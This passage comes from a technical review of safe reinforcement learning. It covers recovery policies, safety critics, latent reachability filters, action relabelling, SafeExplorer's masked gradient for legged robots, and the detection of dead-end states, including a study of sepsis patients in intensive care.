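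Li and colleagues attribute the critic's poor result there to complex dynamics, which they say make accurate long-term risk assessment crucial. But the critic estimates long-term risk, whereas their own method stops after H steps. A better explanation may be that, with a rolling ball, an accurate short forecast is more useful than a long one that the critic has not learned well.

### Why the two studies disagree

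The model-free recovery policy in Recovery RL learned only from the critic and recordings of accidents, whereas the one in FARL learned from 120 examples of successful recovery. Li and colleagues say that such behaviour would be difficult to discover by planning alone. Neither study compared a policy cloned from demonstrations with a planner that minimises risk, or an actor trained only on the critic with FARL's planner. The two studies' results are consistent if demonstrations are better than planning and planning is better than following an unreliable critic.

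FARL's world model may also have been badly suited to planning recoveries. Li and colleagues trained it on recordings of the task and of failures, and used the recovery demonstrations only for the recovery policy. A planner looking for a recovery has to rely on predictions about movements that are rare in the model's training data. FARL's model also stayed frozen while the robot practised, whereas Recovery RL kept training its dynamics model after every episode on the robot's own experience, including its recoveries.

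The planner in Recovery RL minimises risk, whereas the MPPI planner maximises predicted return among the trajectories that meet the safety threshold. The MPPI planner may therefore choose a plan that only just passes. It will also tend to select rewarding plans whose danger the model fails to predict, because they appear safe. It scores each plan by the rewards and costs along it, so a plan in which the ball rolls out of bounds after the last predicted step would count as safe. In Recovery RL, every term of the planner's sum includes an estimate of what happens later.

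Other work suggests that such missed failures are common in learned models. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested world models for robots on action sequences that they had confirmed would fail. A model fine-tuned on the usual training data predicted success for 80 per cent of 484 failing sequences in one simulated benchmark. They then altered successful recordings, for example by weakening the grip, ran the altered actions to see which failed, and trained on both outcomes. This reduced the rate of false success predictions to between 30 and 43 per cent in four training runs. With the same number of failures per task, training on the altered recordings produced a gap of 0.124 between the values predicted for successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for failures collected by running the policy.

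FARL's failure recordings also come from running a policy. They are useful for warning of failure, but they may not teach the model how a different action from the same state would have ended. Xu and colleagues tested much larger models, so it is uncertain how far their result applies to FARL. Their repair also increased the share of successful sequences that the model wrongly predicted would fail, from 31 to 38 per cent in the main comparison.

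Policies can exploit these errors during training. *PlayWorld* (2026) trained a robot policy inside a video model that had learned from demonstrations. Where the video model did not recognise failures, the policy learned to exploit this, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

### Reachability inside a world model

A recovery policy can also be an actor trained inside a learned model, which combines the two approaches in Recovery RL. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) does this with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, replacing the equations of motion that the method normally needs with a world model learned from camera images.

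An encoder turns each observation into a latent state z, and a transition model predicts the next one. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on images labelled safe or failed, outputs a positive number for safe states and a negative number for failures. The safety value then obeys

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

V(z) is the lowest classifier score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can. Suppose the current score is 0.8. If every available action eventually leads to a score of −0.4 or below, V is at most −0.4 and the robot cannot avoid failing. If some sequence of actions keeps the score at 0.2 or above, V is at least 0.2. In practice, Nakamura and colleagues add a discount so that training converges to a single solution. Unlike the safety critic in Recovery RL, V is based on the safest available actions, so the task policy's behavior should not affect it.

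A second network, the safety policy, learns to choose actions that keep V high by training in the world model's predictions. Each simulated run starts from a recorded observation, and in the navigation experiment it lasts only 25 steps, to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the recordings. The method needs examples of failures but no demonstrations of recovery. The safety policy takes over when the world model predicts that a proposed action will lead to a state with V below a small positive threshold.

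In a driving task simple enough to solve exactly, the car could be kept safe from 250 of the starting states tested. The safety policy, which used camera images, succeeded from 240 of them, and a policy given the car's exact position succeeded from 246. The block-lifting task was similar to the one in Recovery RL, with a green block between two red ones. In one failed attempt, V became negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip. The classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen completely.

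For comparison, Nakamura and colleagues trained a critic with the recursion from SQRL in the same world model. Across 50 starting positions, the robot toppled a block 18 times with the unfiltered task policy, 14 times with the SQRL-style critic at a threshold of 0.1, and 10 times with the reachability filter. Four fewer accidents in 50 attempts is weak evidence that the reachability filter is safer than the critic. The critic's sensitivity to its threshold was much clearer. At 0.05, the robot toppled a block 11 times but ran out of time in 35 of the 50 attempts. The reachability filter never prevented the robot from finishing.

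In a further experiment, a real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling any. The training data consisted of 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled the sweets. A policy that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 attempts on its own and in 4 of 15 with the filter. In three of those four attempts, only one sweet fell out. The filter did not interfere with a policy that already lifted the bag properly.

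The same filter worked with bags of other colours from the same brand, but failed to prevent spills with two stiffer bags of another brand that had different contents. With one of these, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not stop it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the old ones, but the transition model had not learned to predict how they would move.

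### When the model is wrong about danger

A gap in the training data can make the filter too cautious or too permissive. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the driving model without any right turns, it classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe the more dangerous error, a filter that is too permissive, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. Their training data had no examples of a car entering a certain forbidden region. When they simulated driving into it, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place on the other side.

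To prevent this, Seo and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much their predictions disagreed. They treated high disagreement as a failure, so the safety policy learned to stay where the model's predictions are reliable. The test task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, the failure rate was 41 per cent without a filter, 30 per cent with the original reachability filter and 20 per cent with the new one. The new filter also raised the share of attempts that ran out of time from 1 to 8 per cent, so most of the additional failures it avoided became unfinished attempts. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that compares the model's recent predictions with what happened and becomes more cautious when they differ.

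A model can also lose information needed for safety decisions. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a simulated ball through a maze containing a block. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The block was visible in the images given to the world model's encoder, but the latent states for the two scenes were almost identical. A filter using these states could not distinguish the two scenes in any of the pairs.

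With a separate encoder trained only to predict collisions, the filter classified both scenes correctly in 86 per cent of pairs. Mootz and colleagues compared this filter with one that used the world model's latent states, setting both to let through about 2 per cent of dangerous actions. The filter with its own encoder then blocked 16 per cent of safe actions, while the one using the latent states blocked 30 per cent. Adding collision labels to the world model's training barely helped. The ball reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals with the separate encoder, the same as without a filter, but only 39 per cent with the world model's latent states.

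These results come from one task and one world model, whose encoder was not trained to reconstruct its input images. The autoencoder in Recovery RL was trained to do so, which somewhat encourages it to encode obstacles, although a small obstacle adds little to the reconstruction error because it covers few pixels. The image network in the model-free version of Recovery RL is more like the separate safety encoder, because it is trained only to predict risk.

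## How the task policy learns while another policy keeps taking over

However the recovery policy picks its actions, the task policy only partly controls the robot it learns from. When the critic blocks a move, the robot makes a different one, and the reward results from that move instead. Takeovers can be frequent early in training, so the task policy needs a way to learn from them.

### One pass through the loop

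Thananjeyan and colleagues store experience in two buffers. The recovery buffer starts with the offline data. The task buffer starts empty, although in the block-lifting tasks a separate set of 1,000 transitions from successful lifts gives the task policy's reward critic a head start.

1. The task policy proposes an action a_task for the current state s.
2. The safety critic estimates the risk of a_task. If the estimate is at or below ε_risk, the executed action a is a_task. If it is higher, the recovery policy supplies a.
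3. The robot executes a, and the system observes the next state s′, the reward r and the cost c.
4. The system stores (s, a_task, s′, r) in the task buffer and (s, a, s′, c) in the recovery buffer.
5. The task policy trains on the task buffer. The safety critic and the recovery policy train on the recovery buffer.

The task policy learns only from rewards and the recovery policy only from constraint costs. The critic checks only the task policy's proposed action, so the robot carries out the recovery policy's action even if that action would also exceed the risk threshold.

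### Crediting the right action

During a takeover, step 4 stores two different actions for the same event. Suppose the gripper is 10 millimetres to the left of a block that it must not topple, and the task policy proposes moving 5 millimetres to the right. The critic estimates a risk of 0.6, above the threshold of 0.35, so the recovery policy moves the gripper 3 millimetres to the left instead. The red block is still on the table, so the reward is −1.

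| Buffer | State | Stored action | Next state | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 10 mm from the block | 5 mm right (proposed) | 13 mm from the block | reward −1 |
| Recovery | 10 mm from the block | 3 mm left (executed) | 13 mm from the block | cost 0 |

The entry in the task buffer is wrong about the physics, because moving right does not take the gripper left, but it correctly records what happens when the task policy proposes that move in that state. If the value of being 13 millimetres away is −12, the training target for the proposal is −1 + 0.99 × (−12) = −12.9. If moving upwards would pass the check and lead to a state with a value of −8, its target is −8.9, so training shifts the task policy towards moving upwards. The task policy learns to avoid the blocked move because it wastes time, without any information about toppling blocks.

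If the task buffer held the executed action, the same step would give the reward critic data about moving 3 millimetres to the left but not about moving right. If the critic happened to rate the move right at −5, nothing would correct that estimate. The task policy would propose the move again on its next visit, and the recovery policy would push the gripper back again.

Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel each takeover in the task buffer, replacing the executed action with the one the task policy proposed. Without this relabelling, the system rarely completed the Object Extraction task. The safety critic and the recovery policy need the executed action because they have to learn what the robot's movements lead to.

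### An altered environment

Relabelling is equivalent to training the task policy in a different environment. If P is the true probability of reaching the next state, the altered environment has

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if Q_risk(s, a) ≤ ε_risk

P′(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a_rec) otherwise

where a_rec is the recovery policy's action in state s. For the task policy, this is an ordinary environment in which violations happen to be unlikely, so a standard algorithm can learn in it without modification.

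Thananjeyan and colleagues say the altered environment keeps the original reward function, but they store the reward for the executed action. The difference has no effect when the reward depends only on the robot's state, such as its distance to a goal. If the reward also penalized motor effort, the altered environment would need to penalize the recovery policy's effort, not the effort the task policy proposed.

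*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Nguyen et al., 2025) gives conditions under which this set-up does not reduce performance. It assumes a perfect filter, which leaves an action alone if the agent can still stay safe forever afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with an action that has this property. The filter must not change over time, and every episode must start in a state from which the agent can stay safe. The paper proves that, under these conditions, the agent never violates a constraint during training, and algorithms known to converge in ordinary environments also converge in the filtered one. The best policy learned there, run through the same filter, gets as much reward as the best policy that is always safe.

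The last result follows from two observations. A perfect filter never changes the actions of an always-safe policy, so that policy earns the same reward with or without the filter. Any other policy becomes always safe once the filter corrects its actions, so it cannot earn more reward than the best always-safe policy. On simulated benchmark tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and matched or exceeded the final performance of unfiltered agents.

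A learned safety critic lets some dangerous actions through and blocks some safe ones, and the recovery policy's replacement action may itself be unsafe. In Recovery RL, the critic and the model-free recovery policy also train after every step. Thananjeyan and colleagues acknowledge that the environment the task policy faces can therefore change within a single episode, and that learning in changing environments is hard to analyse. Their informal argument that the task policy improves steadily assumes that this environment stops changing after pretraining, but in the actual algorithm it keeps changing.

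An entry in the recovery buffer records what the robot physically did, so it remains true as long as the robot and its surroundings stay the same, but an entry in the task buffer can go out of date. If the critic later learns that moving 5 millimetres to the right is safe, the task buffer will still contain a transition that shows the gripper moving left after that proposal. The task buffer holds up to 100,000 transitions in the manipulation tasks and a million in the others, so outdated entries can stay in use for a long time.

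Freezing the critic and the recovery policy after pretraining would remove this problem, but the system did somewhat worse on Object Extraction without the later updates. Further learning therefore seems to matter more on that task than a stable environment.

### Takeovers without a penalty

The recovery policy chooses its action from the state alone. In the example above, proposals to move 5 or 9 millimetres to the right would both be replaced by the same movement to the left and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. The reward critic therefore cannot distinguish a slightly unsafe blocked proposal from a very unsafe one, so the task policy gets little indication of which direction the safe actions are in.

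Markgraf and colleagues studied filters that replace an unsafe action with the closest safe one. A designer can treat the filter as part of the environment, as Recovery RL does, or build it into the policy as a final layer and train through it. Aliasing hurt the second approach more, because the gradient loses every direction that the filter cancels. But with suitable corrections, the second approach matched or outperformed the first across a range of environments.

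When a filter is part of the environment, the usual correction is a reward penalty proportional to how far the filter moved the action. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) lists four ways to record an override: store the proposed action, store it with a penalty, store the executed action, or store both. The paper also compares three kinds of filter on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. On average over five learning algorithms, replacing unsafe actions worked better than moving them to the nearest safe action or restricting the agent's choice in advance. Adding a penalty for each override improved training further. These filters used a reliable model of the dynamics and allowed no violations, so the results may not carry over to a learned critic. A penalty also has to be tuned, which a separate recovery policy was meant to avoid.

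Recovery RL has no such penalty, so the task policy learns to avoid takeovers only when they slow down the task. If a takeover moves the robot somewhere useful, the task policy may learn to rely on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) points out that when the agent credits the reward to the unsafe action it proposed, unsafe proposals can become part of an optimal policy, in which case the filter has to stay on after training.

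*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) bounds the risk of running the learned policy without the intervention filter. The probability that the policy violates a constraint on its own is at most the probability that it does so with the filter, plus the probability that it would trigger an intervention when running alone. For example, if the policy has an accident in 1 per cent of attempts with the filter, and would trigger an intervention in 2 per cent when running alone, it has an accident in at most 3 per cent without the filter. The bound is of little use for a policy that triggers an intervention in most attempts.

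### Why on-policy methods need more care

Relabelling suits Recovery RL because its task policy learns off-policy. Many legged robots instead learn with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy a few times and then discards the batch. The basic update adds up, over the steps t of an attempt,

∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · r(τ)

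where r(τ) is the return of the whole attempt τ and θ stands for the policy's weights. The gradient of the log-probability, called the score function, is the direction in which the weights must change to make action a_t more likely. Actions followed by high returns therefore become more likely. The formula is correct on average only if the policy itself drew the actions.

Suppose the policy draws a number from a bell curve with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. The score for the centre then equals the number drawn, so a draw of 0.7 pushes the centre up and a draw of −0.7 pushes it down equally hard. If every action earns a return of 5, these pushes cancel on average, as they should, because no action is better than another.

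Now suppose a recovery controller takes over and always executes 2, and the return is again 5. If the update treats this action as the policy's own, each step contributes 2 × 5 = 10. The centre drifts towards 2, although that action is no better than the rest, because the attempts come from two policies and the update credits them all to one.

### Leaving recovery steps out of the gradient

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, remove this bias for controllers that take over whenever the robot leaves a designated safe region. Their proof starts from the probability of a whole attempt:

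p(τ) = p(s₁) · ∏_inside π_θ(a_t | s_t) · ∏_outside μ(a_t | s_t) · ∏ P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

Here μ is the recovery controller, and "inside" and "outside" refer to steps within and beyond the safe region. The expected return J_mix is the average of r(τ) under these probabilities. To improve the task policy, training needs to know how J_mix changes with θ. The starting state, the controller and the physics do not depend on θ, so only the product over the inside steps changes. The derivative of that product is the product itself times the sum of its scores, which gives

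∇J_mix = E[ Σ_inside ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) · r(τ) ]

The update therefore sums the score function only over the steps where the task policy acted. The return still covers the whole attempt, including recoveries, so an action that took the robot out of the safe region shares the credit or blame for what followed.

The standard correction for data from another policy is importance sampling, which multiplies each step by π_θ(a | s) / μ(a | s). A deterministic recovery controller puts all its probability on one action, so it has no probability density to divide by, and the ratio is undefined on the steps that need correcting. Capping large ratios does not help. If the controller is random, the ratio exists, but Daneshmand and colleagues show that the per-step version of importance sampling is still generally biased for J_mix. In their measurements, its gradient estimates had up to 13 orders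 of magnitude more variance than those from the masked formula. With ratios capped at 10, the per-step version lost 40 per cent of the reward on one of their tasks.

Daneshmand and colleagues also describe relabelling as a source of bias in on-policy updates, but the formulas suggest that the bias arises only in some cases. If the buffer stores the proposal with its own probability, and the takeover depends only on the state, the proposal has no influence on what follows. Its scores then average to zero, adding noise but no bias. The drift towards 2 in the example arises when the update treats the controller's action as if the task policy had drawn it. In practice, unused proposals may still distort training, because PPO also limits the size of each update and uses a learned baseline.

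The proof does not cover Recovery RL, where whether a takeover happens depends on the proposed action. Changing θ therefore also changes how often takeovers happen, so the task policy needs information from the steps with a takeover. Leaving those steps out would introduce its own bias.

J_mix measures the task policy and the controller together. Daneshmand and colleagues show that it differs from what the task policy earns alone by at most

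2 · r_max · β / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward per step and β is the discounted share of time that the task policy would spend outside the safe region on its own. At γ = 0.99, this is 20,000 · r_max · β. Two returns can never differ by more than 200 · r_max, so the bound is informative only if β is below 1 per cent.

### SafeExplorer in simulation

The full SafeExplorer algorithm adds two components to the masked gradient. The first replaces the reward critic's estimates during recoveries with a direct calculation. Recovery steps earn no reward in training, so if the controller needs k steps to bring the robot back, the state where it took over has γ^k times the value of the state where it handed back control. This penalizes long recoveries. The average recovery lasted 5 steps for one simulated robot and 159 for another, which at γ = 0.99 multiplies the later value by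 0.95 and 0.20, respectively. The second component trains the task policy to imitate the controller's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane; Ant, which has four legs; and a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot with 12 joints. The safe region contained the states within a set distance of the normal upright pose, measured from the body's height and tilt. This region grew during training. For each robot, they first trained a recovery controller to make it stand and stabilise itself, then froze the controller.

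The table compares SafeExplorer with five alternatives, giving the average number of falls during training and the standard deviation over ten runs with different random seeds. One alternative is PPO alone. Two combine PPO with the same recovery controller and relabelled actions, and one of these also subtracts 1 from the reward at every recovery step. The other two, CPO (constrained policy optimisation) and a Lagrangian version of PPO, limit the expected cost without a recovery controller.

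| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Unitree Go1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,899 ± 1,573 | 37,600 ± 11,202 | 17,458 ± 1,950 |
| PPO with recovery and relabelling | 1,298 ± 2,492 | 51,987 ± 7,168 | 1,753 ± 807 |
| PPO with recovery, relabelling and a penalty | 1,135 ± 987 | 55,202 ± 9,929 | 5,410 ± 1,228 |
| CPO | 17 ± 24 | 838 ± 152 | 37,364 ± 4,787 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 9 ± 16 | 3,586 ± 2,515 | 12,859 ± 1,649 |
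| SafeExplorer | 15 ± 15 | 866 ± 718 | 830 ± 216 |

SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on the Go1. CPO fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah and Ant, but earned less reward. On Ant, CPO's average reward was 1,153, compared with 2,698 for SafeExplorer and 259 for PPO.

The version with relabelling and no penalty is not a full test of Recovery RL, because it lacks the learned safety critic and the off-policy training for which Thananjeyan and colleagues designed relabelling. Relabelling worked poorly in this PPO set-up, but that does not show that SafeExplorer is better than Recovery RL.

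Removing components one at a time showed that the masked gradient was not enough on its own. With masking alone, Ant fell about 50,000 times and earned a reward of 222, roughly as bad as PPO. Adding direct calculation of recovery values gave a reward of 174. Adding imitation of successful recoveries raised it to 2,698 and cut the falls to 866.

Masking was still necessary with imitation. When Daneshmand and colleagues removed the mask, the update treated the controller's actions as the task policy's own. These actions were so unlikely under the task policy that the training loss exploded. On the Go1, this version fell about 102,000 times and earned a reward of 86, compared with 626 falls and a reward of 5,049 with the mask.

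A milder unmasked version, in which the updates at recovery steps shrank towards zero, earned more average reward than SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (4,884 against 3,855) and on the Go1 (6,004 against 5,509). But it fell 11 times as often on HalfCheetah and 3.4 times as often on the Go1. The biased update could therefore be the better choice for a robot whose falls have minor consequences.

The headline reductions in falls leave out falls from training the recovery controllers, which numbered 168 on HalfCheetah, 17,723 on Ant and 5,469 on the Go1. Counting all of these towards a single training run shrinks the reductions compared with PPO to factors of 21, 2.0 and 2.8. Spreading them over 40 runs that reuse the same controller raises the factors to 200, 29 and 18.

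The controller also has to be good enough. Ant's controller failed in 8.7 per cent of recoveries, but SafeExplorer still learned the task. In a further test with Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, the weakest controllers led to roughly three times as many falls as PPO alone and prevented the robot from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often a controller rescues the robot from dangerous states before using it for training.

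The designer must also choose the safe region. On the Go1, when the region was so wide that the controller almost never took over, falls dropped by a factor of only 1.6. The method has not yet been shown to work on a physical robot, where the number of training steps would be a problem. The 8 million steps used for HalfCheetah and Ant correspond to about 111 hours of continuous movement.

Daneshmand and colleagues also ran the trained policies with the controller switched off. The Ant policy still earned a reward of 3,124 and fell 90 times during the evaluation, while PPO earned 299 and fell 939 times. The Go1 policy depended more on its controller, which was still active in about 5 per cent of steps at the end of training, and its reward dropped when the controller was off.

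## Dead ends, the states from which no recovery is possible

A recovery policy can help only while some sequence of actions still avoids failure. A car travelling at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle, with no room to steer and a maximum braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop. If the obstacle is 30 metres away, braking at once prevents the crash. If it is 20 metres away, the car will hit it about 1.4 seconds later even with full braking.

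*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2023) uses the example of a braking car to sort states into three groups. In failure states, the accident has happened and the episode ends. Dead ends are not yet failures but lead to one whatever policy the agent follows. All other states are safe, meaning at least one action can lead to another safe state. The grouping depends on the whole state, including speed, so a car 20 metres from the obstacle is safe at 10 metres per second because it can stop in about 6 metres.

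The last chance to prevent the crash is therefore the step before the car enters a dead end.

### Dead ends in planning

Dead ends were already a problem in automated planning, where a program is given the possible outcomes of every action and works out a policy before acting. In a goal-oriented decision process, each action has a cost, and the program looks for the policy with the lowest expected total cost of reaching a goal. Standard algorithms assume that some policy reaches the goal with certainty from every state. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) points out that this assumption excludes many real problems, such as sending a rover to Mars or steering a robot through a building with staircases.

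They define P\*(s) as the highest probability of reaching the goal from state s under any policy, and a dead end as a state with P\*(s) = 0. This definition is broader than the one for the car. A robot locked in an empty room is in a dead end because it cannot reach its goal, but it may never have an accident. The two definitions agree if every attempt ends in either success or failure.

The expected cost of reaching the goal from a dead end is infinite, so value iteration, which repeatedly recalculates the cost of every state from the costs of the states that follow it, never converges. If the agent can avoid all dead ends from its starting state, algorithms that search outward from that state still work, because the estimated costs of dead ends keep rising until the plan no longer includes them.

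If no policy can rule out a dead end, the designer has to decide how heavily to penalise it. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a traveller who remembers on the day of a concert in another city that they have a ticket. A private jet would almost certainly arrive in time, while an airline connection is much cheaper but might fail. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the airline is the better choice. For climbers on Mount Everest, a dead end means death, and no finite penalty seems right. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost, so Kolobov and colleagues choose the policies with the highest probability of reaching the summit and, among those, the least costly. A high enough finite penalty leads to the same policy.

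A finite penalty for dead ends can also make a state from which the goal is still reachable look worse than a dead end. Suppose a dead end costs 100, and the only action available in some state costs 2, reaches the goal 1 per cent of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. That state's expected cost is 2 + 0.99 × 100 = 101. Kolobov and colleagues solve this by letting the agent give up and accept the penalty wherever continuing would cost more.

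Planners also use dead ends to guide or prune their search, according to *First-Order Dead End Situations for Policy Guidance in Relational Problems*. A learning agent without a model cannot calculate in advance where the dead ends are. It sees only the eventual failure, possibly long after the mistake that caused it.

### Limiting risky exploration

In *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues (2019) studied environments with many dead ends and a distant reward. They call the resulting difficulty the bridge effect. For example, suppose an agent must take 20 steps across a narrow bridge, and a quarter of its random moves go over the edge while the rest take it forward. It will get across about once in 315 attempts, so an algorithm that explores at random will rarely see the reward.

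"Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning" proposes a condition called security, which limits how often the agent may try an action that probably leads to a dead end. A separate value function, learned alongside the task, sets the limit for each action, and any exploration policy can be made to follow it. The paper applies the condition to a random walk and compares this secure random walk with standard exploration methods on tasks including the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

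### Why the value of a dead end is exactly −1

*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) adapts the condition to previously recorded data. Its method, Dead-end Discovery, identifies actions to avoid. This takes less information than finding the best action, because a record of bad outcomes may be enough to advise against a treatment even when the best treatment is unknown.

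The method defines two learning problems on the same recorded data. In the first, the reward is −1 when an attempt ends badly and 0 at every other step. In the second, it is +1 when an attempt ends well and 0 otherwise. Both use a discount factor γ of 1, so delay does not change the value of an outcome. The optimal value functions are Q_D for the first problem and Q_R for the second.

An attempt can end badly only once, so its total reward in the first problem is either −1 or 0, and the average total is minus the probability of a bad outcome. Q_D(s, a) is this average when the agent makes the best possible decisions after taking action a in state s, so −Q_D(s, a) is the lowest possible probability of a bad outcome after that action.

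From a dead end, every possible future ends badly, so the total reward is always −1 and so is its average, however random the environment is and however long the failure takes to arrive. Conversely, if the average is −1, every possible future ends badly. With γ = 1, the Bellman equation makes Q_D(s, a) an average over the possible next states, and no term in that average can be below −1. If the average is −1, every term must be −1, so every possible next state is either the bad outcome or another state with value −1. The same reasoning applies from there, until the attempt ends badly.

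With a discount below 1, the value would also depend on how far away the failure is, so it would not identify dead ends on its own. Removing the discount can cause problems when an agent might never reach an outcome, but a hospital stay always ends.

Fatemi and colleagues split the risk into three parts:

−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

For a state s and action a, P_D is the probability that the action leads to a dead end, and F_D is the probability that it leads directly to the bad outcome. M_D is the probability that it leads to neither, but the attempt still ends badly by chance even if the best decisions are made afterward.

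The security condition applies to the first two parts. If P_D + F_D is at least λ, the policy may choose the action with a probability of at most 1 − λ. A treatment with an 80 per cent chance of leading to a dead end or death should be given at most 20 per cent of the time. Checking this directly would require knowing every dead end in advance, but a simple rule guarantees it:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

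Because M_D cannot be negative, −Q_D is at least P_D + F_D, which is at least λ, so 1 + Q_D is at most 1 − λ. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead end 60 per cent of the time and to immediate death 10 per cent of the time. In the other 30 per cent of cases the patient can still recover, but one in five of these patients dies even with the best care. Then Q_D = −(0.6 + 0.1 + 0.06) = −0.76. The rule caps the probability of choosing the treatment at 24 per cent, while the security condition alone would allow 30 per cent.

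The rule is more lenient than the threshold in Recovery RL, which blocks a risky action every time. Under the rule, an action with a 50% chance of leading to a dead end can still be chosen up to half the time. The rule cannot be followed in some states, such as dead ends, where every action has a probability limit of 0 but the agent still has to choose one.

Fatemi and colleagues also define rescue states, the counterpart of dead ends. From a rescue state, some sequence of decisions reaches a good outcome with certainty, and the best available action has a Q_R of 1. Unlike a dead end, a rescue state does not guarantee the outcome, because a wrong decision can lead out of it.

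Learned estimates never match the optimal values exactly, so in practice a state counts as a likely dead end if its estimates of both Q_D and Q_R fall below set thresholds. Q_R serves as a check on Q_D. An error in Q_D matters most at the dead ends. If the estimate there reaches only −0.9 instead of −1, the guaranteed limit for the treatment with an 80 per cent risk rises from 20 to 28 per cent. Deep reinforcement learning tends to overestimate values, which here makes states look safer than they are and leads to fewer false alarms but more missed dangers.

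Under certain assumptions, an agent has to fully learn only the values of dead ends. A dead end leads only to other dead ends or to the bad outcome, so its value does not depend on the rest of the environment. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that learning what to avoid can be an exponentially smaller problem than learning what to do.

### The Life-Gate grid

Fatemi and colleagues illustrate the method with a small grid called Life-Gate. An agent can move in four directions or stay where it is, and each attempt ends at a life gate or a death gate. In ordinary cells, any action has a 40 per cent chance of moving the agent one cell to the right instead of being carried out. One area of the grid consists of dead ends, where every action moves the agent one cell to the right with a probability of 70 per cent and otherwise leaves it in place, until it reaches a death gate.

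The agent sees only its coordinates, so a dead end looks like any other cell. If the death gate is seven cells away, the agent will spend ten steps on average choosing actions that have no effect before it receives any signal that something was wrong.

The researchers trained both value functions with Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, and stopped before the values had fully settled. Apart from a few cells, the dead-end area had a value of −1 in the first problem and 0 in the second. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most dead ends from the other cells, but they missed some dead ends in the top row, and a corner cell looked more dangerous than it was. A threshold of −0.2 also picked up cells close to the dead-end area, where a warning could still help.

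### Sepsis patients in intensive care

The main test used records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of the 19,611 patients, 1,881 died. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and described each step by 44 measurements, such as blood pressure and heart rate. They sorted doctors' decisions into 25 categories, one for each combination of five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

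A single set of measurements does not show how a patient reached that state, so one neural network compressed each patient's history into 64 numbers. It learned to do this by predicting the next measurements. Two more networks used the 64 numbers to estimate Q_D and Q_R for all 25 treatments. The researchers trained the networks on 75 per cent of the patients, used 5 per cent for validation, and tested on the remaining 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died. Deaths were rare, so they added two final steps that ended in death to every training batch of 62.

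A treatment received a red flag if its estimated Q_D was below −0.25 and its estimated Q_R was below 0.75. To flag a patient's overall state, the researchers used the median of the 25 estimates because the highest could easily be the result of an error. The table shows the percentage of patients with a red flag at various times before the end of their record.

| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged, patients who died | Treatment flagged, survivors | State flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors |
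|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| 24 | 12.2% | 0.6% | 10.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 14.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 13.4% | 0.6% | 17.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 20.1% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.3% |

Red flags were rare among survivors and far more common among patients who died. Even so, four hours before the end of the record, 78 per cent of the patients who died had no red flag on their state. The researchers chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients, so the error rates are probably somewhat too low.

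In the first eight hours after arrival, 89 per cent of the patients who died had no flag. A further analysis covered 151 patients with records from at least 24 hours before their first flag to 16 hours after it. About half of them survived. Before the flag, survivors and non-survivors had similar estimated values and similar scores on SOFA, a standard measure of organ failure. The estimated values began to fall four to eight hours before the flag. After the flag they improved slightly in both groups, then kept rising for survivors and fell sharply for non-survivors.

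Fatemi and colleagues conclude that dead ends exist among these patients and that treatment may have contributed to some of them. The treatments doctors gave had clearly worse estimates than the fifth-best of the 25 options. At the turning point, they had also sharply increased both fluids and vasopressors.

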